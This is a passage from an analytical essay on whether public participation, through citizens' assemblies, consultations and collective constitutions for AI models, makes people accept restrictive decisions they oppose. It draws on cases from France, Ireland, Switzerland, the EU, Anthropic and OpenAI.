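Ignoring the panel lowered perceived fairness as much as following it raised it, and lowered acceptance slightly more than following it raised it. Adopting only one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower the ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 of a point. The results were much the same when the comparison group read that the government had consulted experts and interest groups. There was some sign that ignoring the panel reduced acceptance most among people who disliked the measures the government chose instead. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result and the one for partial adoption as exploratory.

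These figures allow a rough estimate of when an assembly is worth the risk. Suppose a government will either follow its advice entirely, with probability p, or ignore it entirely. The expected effect on acceptance is zero when

0.45p − 0.53(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.53 / 0.98 ≈ 0.54.

A government that thinks it has less than a 54% chance of following the advice would do better, on this measure, not to ask. Partial adoption makes the calculation less favourable. If *x* is the acceptance lost when a government adopts only part of the advice, the OECD's proportions give an average effect of

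(0.4 × 0.45) − (0.5 × *x*) − (0.1 × 0.53) = 0.127 − 0.5*x*.

With *x* between 0.15 and 0.32, the result ranges from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.03, which is practically nothing. Van Dijk and Lefevere also cite research on 39 participatory processes in Spain, where authorities implemented all of the advice in one case out of ten, part of it in eight and none of it in one. Those proportions give a loss of 0.13 to 0.26. Real effects would be weaker because many people never hear about an assembly or what happened to its proposals. Adopting nine proposals out of ten may also annoy people less than adopting one out of two.

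Ignoring an assembly's advice lowered acceptance by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Belgium but had no detectable effect in Ireland. Honouring the advice raised acceptance by similar amounts in the two countries, 0.08 in Belgium and 0.06 in Ireland. The reason for the difference is unclear. The Irish respondents might have been expected to mind more, because the overruled assembly had always recommended what they wanted. Rejecting a basic income may look like an ordinary disagreement about a large and expensive reform, whereas swapping one modest transport measure for another may look arbitrary. The Belgian sample also contained too many men and too many older, well-educated and politically interested people, who may pay more attention to broken promises.

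### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

After the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a rise in fuel tax, French President Emmanuel Macron convened an assembly of 150 randomly selected people to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He made an unusually explicit promise that their proposals would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. On Arnstein's ladder, keeping this promise would have raised the assembly from placation to close to delegated power.

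The members presented 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days, Macron accepted all of them except a 4% tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament then narrowed many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, but the law set the threshold at two and a half. Macron said that 150 citizens writing something down did not make it the Bible or the Koran. In 2021, a plan to hold a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution collapsed because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

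Estimates of how much the government adopted depend on what counts as adoption. Macron initially said he had accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, or 98%. In early 2021, before parliament passed the climate law, the environmental news site Reporterre compared the proposals with what the government had done or put in its bill. It judged that the government had rejected 53%, weakened 37% and adopted 10% intact. By that count, nearly half of the proposals had survived in some form, though only a tenth had survived as written. These percentages give every proposal equal weight, although a single rule on home renovation could cut emissions more than a dozen about labels and advertising.

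The members were disappointed with the government's response. When they met in February 2021 to assess it, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of ten for taking up their proposals. They still thought citizens' conventions could improve democracy, so they apparently blamed the government and not the format.

The wider public's reaction is harder to judge. Polls in 2020 found majority support for most of the main proposals, but most people opposed the lower speed limit. Many of them were presumably relieved when Macron rejected it, which fits the Belgian finding that people who like the government's choice are less bothered that it overruled an assembly. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether the French would have accepted the climate law more readily if Macron had never convened the convention, or had promised less when he did.

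Macron's promise not to filter the convention's proposals seems to have been the main mistake, because it made every amendment by a ministry look like a breach of faith. Without that promise, the government could have presented the convention as moderately influential, since it adopted 10% of the proposals intact and a further 37% in weaker form.

### What Ireland adopted and what it shelved

Ireland's assemblies have a better reputation, largely because two of them led to referendums that changed the constitution. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. A later assembly of citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary change in 2018.

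Irish governments have also let proposals lapse. The convention that recommended same-sex marriage also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum on this but abandoned it. In 2017, 89% of the assembly's members supported a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, but the government did not introduce one. In 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care before the vote.

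Two differences from France may explain why the disappointments did less damage to the Irish model. An Irish government cannot amend the constitution without a referendum, so voters decided the most prominent questions. The government had also promised its constitutional convention less than Macron promised the French one. It said it would respond in parliament to each recommendation within four months and, if it agreed, give a timetable for a referendum. Its replies were often late, but it had never promised to pass on every recommendation.

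The Irish successes are a weak precedent for AI restrictions. Legalising same-sex marriage and abortion removed restrictions, while the farm tax would have burdened a well-organised industry. France's speed limit and dividend tax would also have burdened identifiable groups. These few cases suggest, but cannot establish, that governments are most likely to drop recommendations that, like a compute limit, impose a burden on an identifiable group.

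Adoption is also an imperfect measure of influence. In a thesis on the Irish assembly's climate recommendations, Hamilton found that many matched policies decision-makers already preferred. Members of the parliamentary committee that considered them also knew about flaws in the assembly's design, which affected how they responded to controversial proposals. Such flaws can give politicians an excuse to ignore proposals they dislike.

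### Whether giving reasons repairs the damage

A government that does not follow an assembly's advice can at least explain why. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) provides the best evidence that this helps. Using a survey experiment and a study of a real decision, it found that listening and explaining work better than adapting to majority opinion.

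This need not contradict the Belgian experiment, in which people cared a great deal about whether the government followed citizens' advice. Following the majority does little to comfort people in the minority, who get the same unwelcome policy and learn that most people wanted it. An explanation is at least addressed to them, but it can reassure them only if they believe that the politicians paid attention, which people on the losing side tend to doubt.

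In two scenario experiments, Esaiasson (2010), *Will citizens take no for an answer?*, kept an unfavourable decision the same and varied how individual officials behaved. The officials' behaviour affected whether people accepted the decision, but much less than whether people felt the officials had treated them fairly. People who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept the refusal, regardless of how the officials treated them.

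In *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien designed two Belgian survey experiments, on climate and safety policy, in which politicians depart from a mini-public's recommendations and differ in how they respond to them. They hypothesize that a public justification reduces the damage because it signals that the politicians considered the advice. They cite earlier research in which justifications increased acceptance even among people the decision went against. The hypothesis is plausible, but a justification might not recover the whole half-point of acceptance that Van Dijk and Lefevere found a government loses by ignoring a panel.

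Reasons for rejecting advice on AI may also be unusually hard to share. If a government rejected an assembly's compute limit because of secret intelligence about a rival country's progress, it could not show the public its evidence, and neither could a company that cited confidential test results. People would have to take the explanation on trust, and those who supported the advice would be the least willing to do so.

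### When an empty consultation works

The frustration effect gives authorities a practical reason not to hold sham consultations, but it protects people only if they can tell the consultation was a sham. MacCoun worries that if they can't tell, and are content once someone has listened to them respectfully, an authority can easily use a hearing to distract them from an unjust result.

People have a strong desire to be heard. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced informal arbitration hearings for disputes over car accidents, hoping to reduce the number of trials. Instead, many people who would have settled privately chose a hearing, and the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

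MacCoun also describes a settlement conference in which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one lawyer feared his client would refuse them because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. Her testimony had no effect on the terms, and the judge had arranged the scene to make her feel as if she had been in a trial. The terms may still have been fair, and she may have been better off.

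Lind and colleagues drew a similar warning from their own experiment, in which the experimenter did not hide that participants' views had no effect. They thought hiding this was more common in real life, and they expected a chance to speak to mislead people even more easily when decision-makers did so.

Some critics of this research describe the fair process effect as a form of "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing their real interests. One objection is that this is condescending, since scholars have no special authority to tell people what they ought to want. MacCoun adds that psychologists often consider it healthy to come to terms with what one can't change. It is also unclear which of a person's judgements to respect. In research by Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind, people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one most likely to get them a good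 result, but afterwards they judged it by how well they had been treated. The later judgement may reflect experience or be a way of making peace with a loss.

MacCoun proposes checking whether people's beliefs about the process are true, rather than ruling on what they should want. Researchers could ask participants in a consultation how much influence they think they had, and compare their answers with what the authority did with their comments. If people approve of a process while understanding that it gave them little influence, there is little to object to, but if their approval depends on a mistake that the authority encouraged, the authority has manipulated them. Acceptance scores can be the same in both cases, so a company or government that judges a consultation only by how content people are afterwards cannot know whether it has manipulated them.

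In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of a related problem, "participation-washing", in which technology companies use the language of participation to make a project look more democratic or ethical than it is. Machine learning already depends on many forms of participation that are not democratic, such as the work of people who label images for low pay, or for nothing when they have to prove to a website that they are human. They distinguish this work from consultation, in which designers ask for people's views at certain points in a project, and from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. They want organisations to recognise low-paid and unpaid contributions as work, and to stop presenting brief consultations as shared power.

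This critique is more about the exploitation of participants than about acceptance, but the two are connected. A company gains legitimacy as soon as it announces a public-input exercise, but outsiders may never learn whether the input changed a model. Macron had to present a bill that journalists could compare with 149 published proposals, while a company can keep both the input and how it was used private. When it does, the frustration effect offers users very little protection.

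### Four questions to ask of a consultation

1. Was the decision still open? A hearing held after the authority has made up its mind can still be honest if the authority says so, as Lind and colleagues' experimenter did. Conditions that participants are unlikely to meet can close a decision almost as firmly, as when Facebook let users vote on its policies but made the result binding only if 30% of them took part.

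2. Who set the question? Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, and might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was a possibility. A company that asks how politely its chatbot should refuse a request has similarly left out whether it should refuse at all.

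3. Did the authority owe a reasoned reply, and to whom? Governments often commit themselves to responding to an assembly by a certain date. But as an article published by openDemocracy points out, the members have gone home by then and the organisers have dispersed, so nobody may be left to check whether the response is adequate. Somebody needs to have that job before the assembly begins.

4. Did anything change that would not have changed anyway? In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in how to be better consumers. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to replace the lessons with new credit institutions. That is better evidence of influence than a long list of adopted recommendations that officials had already favoured.

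## What happened when citizens and companies were consulted on AI rules

No published experiment appears to have tested whether opponents of a restrictive AI rule accept it more readily when the public has helped make it. The closest experiments either presented participants with decisions they opposed on other subjects or asked about AI without presenting such a decision. Universities, charities and governments have convened citizens to discuss AI, but most haven't checked whether other people accepted the results. The European Union has also let AI companies help shape a code that they could then sign or refuse, which provides rare evidence of how regulated firms respond.

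### The closest experiments

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. However they voted, participants were told each time that the decision had gone against them. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, including some of those interviewed, explored a chart of other people's likely positions and could listen to recordings of those people describing relevant experiences.

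Those who used the chart trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations. They were also more willing to abide by them, by 0.34 standard deviations, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their support for the proposals hardly changed, so the chart seems to have helped people accept decisions they disagreed with rather than changed their minds. However, the comparison was weak, because people without the chart saw little more than the result. One of them suspected that the process was rigged.

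The interview gave people more voice, and they did feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But it did not significantly increase their trust in the decisions or their willingness to abide by them. It also seems to have cancelled most of the chart's effect on trust:

Effect of the chart without an interview: 0.71

Effect of the chart after an interview: 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the people they interviewed felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing, which resembles the frustration effect. But the researchers recruited the other participants separately, and only the interviewed ones had to come back a week later, so the two groups may have differed from the start. One interviewed participant said afterwards that they would feel heard if the vote went their way, but not otherwise.

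If the pattern holds for AI, a company that wants users to tolerate its chatbot's refusals might do better to let them hear from people the refusals protect than to ask users for more of their own opinions.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied a decision about AI safety itself, but one in which no group clearly lost out. They asked 746 Americans to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. On the topic of privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three processes. In one, they joined a text discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the baseline, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget.

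The table shows, in standardised units, how much more favourably people rated the first two processes than the baseline. The last column gives the agent's gain as an approximate share of the gain from speaking in person.

| Measure | Agent speaks for the person | Person speaks | Agent's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
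| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived procedural fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People found being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves, but less satisfying. One complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". All three processes gave people some voice, so the experiment cannot show what happens when they have none. It also did not measure whether people whose priorities received little money would accept the budget. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that would have to follow many of the rules such a system might produce.

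The later test used budgets because general policies had caused too little disagreement. In the earlier one, agents representing simulated citizens wrote policies for governing AI swarms (large groups of AI agents working together). The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round. Real citizens are presumably less agreeable, but they too may find it easier to endorse a principle than to decide who should pay for it.

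Other experiments have varied who takes part in regulating AI. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026) ask people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden to compare regulatory arrangements that involve different stakeholders. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán ask 1,200 Spaniards how much they would trust designs for an EU agency that put different groups on its management board and ethics committee. Both experiments are about trust in a regulator, so they don't show whether people would accept a particular restriction they had opposed.

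Being heard may also matter more in a person's own case than in the design of a policy. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to judge proposals to use algorithms in government programmes. Explanations, notice, a chance to be heard and human supervision made the proposals more acceptable. They had also expected stakeholder engagement to help, but do not list it among the key components of public support. This fits Esaiasson and colleagues' distinction between individual decisions and policies.

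The nearest evidence on restrictions on AI behaviour comes from social media. Participants in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) considered a panel of experts more legitimate than a jury of users for deciding which posts a platform should remove, partly because they distrusted their peers' judgement. A company that let its users write a chatbot's rules could face the same objection.

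### Information and personal experience

Participation may also persuade people by informing them. Yotam Margalit's team tested how information and experience affect opinions about AI, in an experiment described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. In February 2023, they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. More than 1,500 American workers completed all three waves of the study.

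A few days after the first survey, either an algorithm or a named human employee assigned each worker to a task. Some got the more attractive task, which paid $3, and others got a less attractive one, which paid $1. Both tasks involved the same work, rating eight comments by experts. The comments were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its harms, or about fashion, depending on the worker's group. Another survey, which appeared to come from an unrelated employer, followed four to seven days later.

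Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But the experience did not change their views on using AI in government, even when the algorithm had turned them down for the better job. By contrast, reading about AI's benefits made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and reading about its harms made them 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. Sceptics became more favourable after reading about benefits, and supporters became less favourable after reading about harms.

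An assembly that publicised its evidence might therefore persuade some opponents of a restriction. But a company could also sway people against the restriction, and in the experiment positive comments had the stronger effect on average. The experiment measured support for using AI, not acceptance of limits on it. In early 2023, only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Republicans and Democrats held similar views. Margalit said the opportunity to build a broad coalition might be temporary. Opinions may be harder to change once parties take sides.

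### An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, convened 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days, in collaboration with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey about AI and 177 were willing to attend. They then used a weighted lottery to pick members who would reflect the region's mix of ages, sexes, education levels, cantons and political orientations.

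The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. For example, people with a university-level education made up 49% of the volunteers but only 37.5% of the final members. The organisers do not list attitudes to AI among their selection criteria, although their survey had asked about them. Of the respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society, 30% were neutral and 31% felt negative. Matching the members to those figures would have made it harder for either side to dismiss the assembly as stacked. In Germann's Irish experiment, that suspicion greatly reduced acceptance.

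Most of the assembly's 20 proposals would create or fund something. The members asked for a federal AI office, lasting support for research, public education, and more money for activities such as sport and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person. A few proposals would restrict or burden somebody, including a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, and legislation with an independent body to audit compliance. In their opening message, the members also asked for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously.

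The members thought AI was perhaps developing too rapidly for politics, but they wanted politicians to act faster and did not propose a pause or a compute limit. This is a little surprising, since 63% of the survey respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. The members may have been less worried than the respondents or preferred other remedies.

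The assembly does well on one of the four questions about tokenistic participation, because its members chose their own five priorities, but it does worse on the other three. No particular decision was pending, and the organisers' report does not mention any authority that had promised to reply. Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but the organisers describe the proposals only as a basis for future reflection. Some proposals are so broad that it would be hard to tell whether they had made a difference. A new federal AI office would be easy to notice, but Switzerland already funds AI research, so an increase in funding might have happened without the assembly.

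A university was in some ways a good choice of organiser, because 57% of survey respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But EPFL also had an interest in the outcome. Its AI Center helped pay for the assembly, a professor from the centre gave the introductory lecture, and one of the assembly's proposals was for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Members still rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and they left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. An outsider who wanted strict limits might wonder whether their views changed because they had learned something or because the organisers had persuaded them.

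The members were highly satisfied with the final report, but nobody appears to have asked other residents whether they would accept the proposals. The survey of 734 people took place before the assembly, so it could not measure acceptance of them.

### Two consultations on AI in health care

An Irish citizens' jury on AI in health care asked for stronger restrictions. IPPOSI, an organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, convened the 24 jurors between September and December 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, they made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them. They wanted a statutory regulator that could license users of AI, monitor them and penalise breaches, a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public, and contingency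 plans in case AI systems failed.

The Irish Times describes the jurors as representative of the population, but RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported beforehand that any adult living in Ireland could apply. Open applications probably attract people who are especially interested in the subject, even if the organisers then choose a balanced group. Hospitals and technology companies disadvantaged by the new rules could use this to question the jury's authority.

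IPPOSI chose the jury's topic but not its conclusions. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, classes the exercise as one that "involves" the public, which normally means that organisers commit to considering people's concerns. But IPPOSI could not make that commitment for the government, so the jurors had to write an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise, and IPPOSI's chair called for immediate work on a national strategy. A senior official in the health service welcomed the emphasis on keeping people at the heart of care, but that did not amount to a promise to create a regulator. If one is created, the jury's influence will still be uncertain, because the EU's AI law also requires Ireland to supervise some medical uses of AI.

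An Irish parliamentary committee has repeatedly called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. A government that convened one could at least commit to responding to its recommendations, as the Irish government did with its constitutional convention.

The British consultation had a much clearer route to a decision. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes workshops the research company ran for the Health Foundation, a charity, in March and April 2026. The 78 participants, who broadly reflected the UK population, met online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. They saw large potential benefits in medical AI but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption.

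The Health Foundation was a research partner of a national commission on regulating AI in health care. In September 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published the commission's proposals as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The accompanying announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, lists the public's conditions for supporting AI as strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when AI is used in someone's care. The commission said its recommendations responded directly to these views. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in its response on 6 October, less than four weeks after the proposals came out.

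This looks better than the record of most mini-publics, but the government accepted the commission's recommendations, not a list drawn up by the 78 participants. The commission's engagement report also covers focus groups, an open public meeting, and round tables with professional bodies and the technology industry. The decision was still open during the workshops, and the government replied publicly. It is unclear whether the participants changed anything, but comparing the commission's plans before and after the workshops could help to answer that.

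Participants had ranked oversight above speed, but the commission presented its plan as a way to accelerate the adoption of safe AI. One proposal is to authorise new models in stages, much as Britain licenses drivers. This could satisfy both aims if the early stages involve real supervision. If officials mainly use the stages to bring products into hospitals sooner, participants might feel that the commission had used their support for a different purpose.

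The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines findings from the workshops with nationally representative polling, so it includes the views of people who did not attend. The charity published it before the government responded, so the polling can show what people wanted from regulation, but not whether people who wanted a different outcome accepted the government's decision.

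### A panel that met after the main decision

During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents. They spent three weekends between February and April developing a citizens' view of AI in the EU. Negotiators had already reached a political agreement in December 2023 on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which bans some uses of AI and strictly regulates others. The panel therefore came too late to influence the most important restrictions, but it could still inform how governments applied the law or what they did next.

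A late panel need not be tokenistic if the organisers explain what is still undecided. But a discussion of AI among 60 people after the AI Act would give the Act's opponents little reason to accept its bans.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Getting an official response would be even harder for an international assembly, because no single government would be obliged to reply. Its organisers would need commitments from several governments in advance.

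### How companies responded to the EU's code of practice

The AI Act also places obligations on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Independent experts led the drafting from late 2024, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and groups representing copyright holders. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

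Model developers could attend their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this favoured large technology companies, while civil society groups had fewer opportunities to speak. If having a say makes firms more willing to accept rules, the leading developers should have been especially willing to sign.

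OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which owns Facebook, refused to sign despite being consulted, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the requirements of the AI Act.

Google's response comes closest to accepting an unwelcome rule. It signed the code while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. But it had good reasons to sign even if it thought the process was unfair. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The Act also binds their competitors in the European market, unlike a pause that one company adopts alone. The EU did not exclude a comparable group of developers from the drafting,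 so nobody can separate the effect of participation from these incentives.

xAI's partial signature is also informative. The company accepted the chapter on the gravest risks and rejected those on transparency and copyright. This suggests that firms do not necessarily object most to safety rules. What a rule would cost them may matter more than how much say they had in writing it, since the same process produced all three chapters.

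Companies had a real say in the code. Legislators had already fixed the basic obligations, but the details were still open, and participants could comment on successive drafts. Critics worried that the companies had too much influence. Changes that made the code easier for developers to sign could also have made it look less fair to groups with less access. Signatures measure only the companies' acceptance of the code, because civil society groups and copyright holders had nothing to sign.

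## Public input into what AI models may say and do

The EU's code applies to companies that develop AI, but most people encounter restrictions those companies wrote themselves, when a chatbot refuses a request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how their models should behave. Some of the answers changed a model or a rule, but none of the companies appears to have tested whether public input makes users more willing to accept a refusal. Older evidence from social media suggests that public input would matter less than whether users agree with the refusal.

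### From a written rule to a refusal

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, for instance on helping someone make a bomb. Many defaults concern matters such as tone, so users can usually get the model to mock them if they ask. Some rules prevent refusals. For example, the model should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first making the user justify the idea ethically.

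A written rule does not affect users until developers train a model to follow it. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Further training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer. The result never matches the document exactly. OpenAI says that training can lag behind its Model Spec, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and miss unusual situations. Separate systems that monitor conversations and enforce the company's usage policies also affect what users get.

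Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a drug would be fatal, and it refuses. The decision went against her, but she can't easily tell whether the developer intended the refusal or a training error caused it. She probably doesn't know who wrote the rule or whether anyone asked the public about it. A consultation she has never heard of cannot make the refusal seem fairer to her. The chatbot could mention the consultation when it refuses, but if she distrusts the company, she may dismiss this as advertising.

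### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let a sample of Americans write the principles for a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The 1,002 adults in the sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

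The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Participants normally had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then had to make many choices of their own. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

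Next, they used software to sort the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

Score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that appeals to 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores only 0.475, although most participants support it. A statement needed about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so even support from 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have fallen just short, at 0.72. The researchers chose this threshold because they wanted 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, to make the training more likely to work, rather than because they thought a principle needs that much support. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became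 "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a collective constitution still involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose also govern everyone else. The scoring method reduces this problem by leaving out contentious rules, since every principle needed the support of at least 72% of each group. If one group had strongly opposed a safety rule, it would have been excluded, however necessary it was. The method therefore limits how many people are governed by principles they oppose, but it doesn't show how to reconcile people to a rule they dislike.

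Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well in tests of mathematics and language understanding, and people who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

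Participation evidently changed which requests the model refused, without making it uniformly more or less restrictive. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. When they asked about legalising murder, the public's model argued against it, while the other tended to avoid the subject. But the public's model was more likely to decline survey questions about political opinions.

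Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still be happy with the results of a fair process for choosing them. This is close to the fair process effect, but their evaluations compared the models' answers and did not test how willing people were to accept an unwelcome answer after learning who had written the rules. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that constitutions written by the public can match or exceed developers' constitutions in legitimacy, but the evaluations do not support that claim.

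Anthropic adopted only one principle from the public's constitution in its later models, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). That principle, which encourages respect for disability rights, was added to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. Anthropic replaced that list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. The researchers had told participants that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did, but most of those rules were not used to train the chatbot that Anthropic's customers use.

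### OpenAI's grants and surveys

Also in 2023, OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave grants of $100,000 to ten teams across 12 countries to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The grants paid for prototypes, so they did not themselves decide any rule for ChatGPT. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research that includes such experiments, lists their problems: public opinion shifted frequently, the selection of participants was biased, and people's views on polarising issues were difficult to combine. The survey concludes that major developers have explored efforts to democratise AI alignment, but that these efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

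OpenAI later began consulting people about the Model Spec itself. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes made that February, though the participants were not yet broadly representative.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more complete exercise. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. It showed each person five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices, but not to comment on the Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

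On average, people agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with the rules, not acceptance of rules that people dislike. It may also be too high, because developers had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

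OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested amendments and tested which would bring the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some preferences that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals, but the company did not check the final versions with participants. It acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy.

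OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, lists some of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic or politician. Many participants also wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) suggests that people may not fully consider safety risks during a brief ranking exercise.

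In both cases where OpenAI held back from adopting what participants wanted, they wanted a looser rule than the company did. Public input does not necessarily support restrictions, and a company that asks for it may have to defend a restriction against the people it consulted. OpenAI explained its decisions, which many governments don't do after a citizens' assembly. But it didn't measure whether the explanation satisfied the participants who had wanted looser rules, or how ordinary users reacted.

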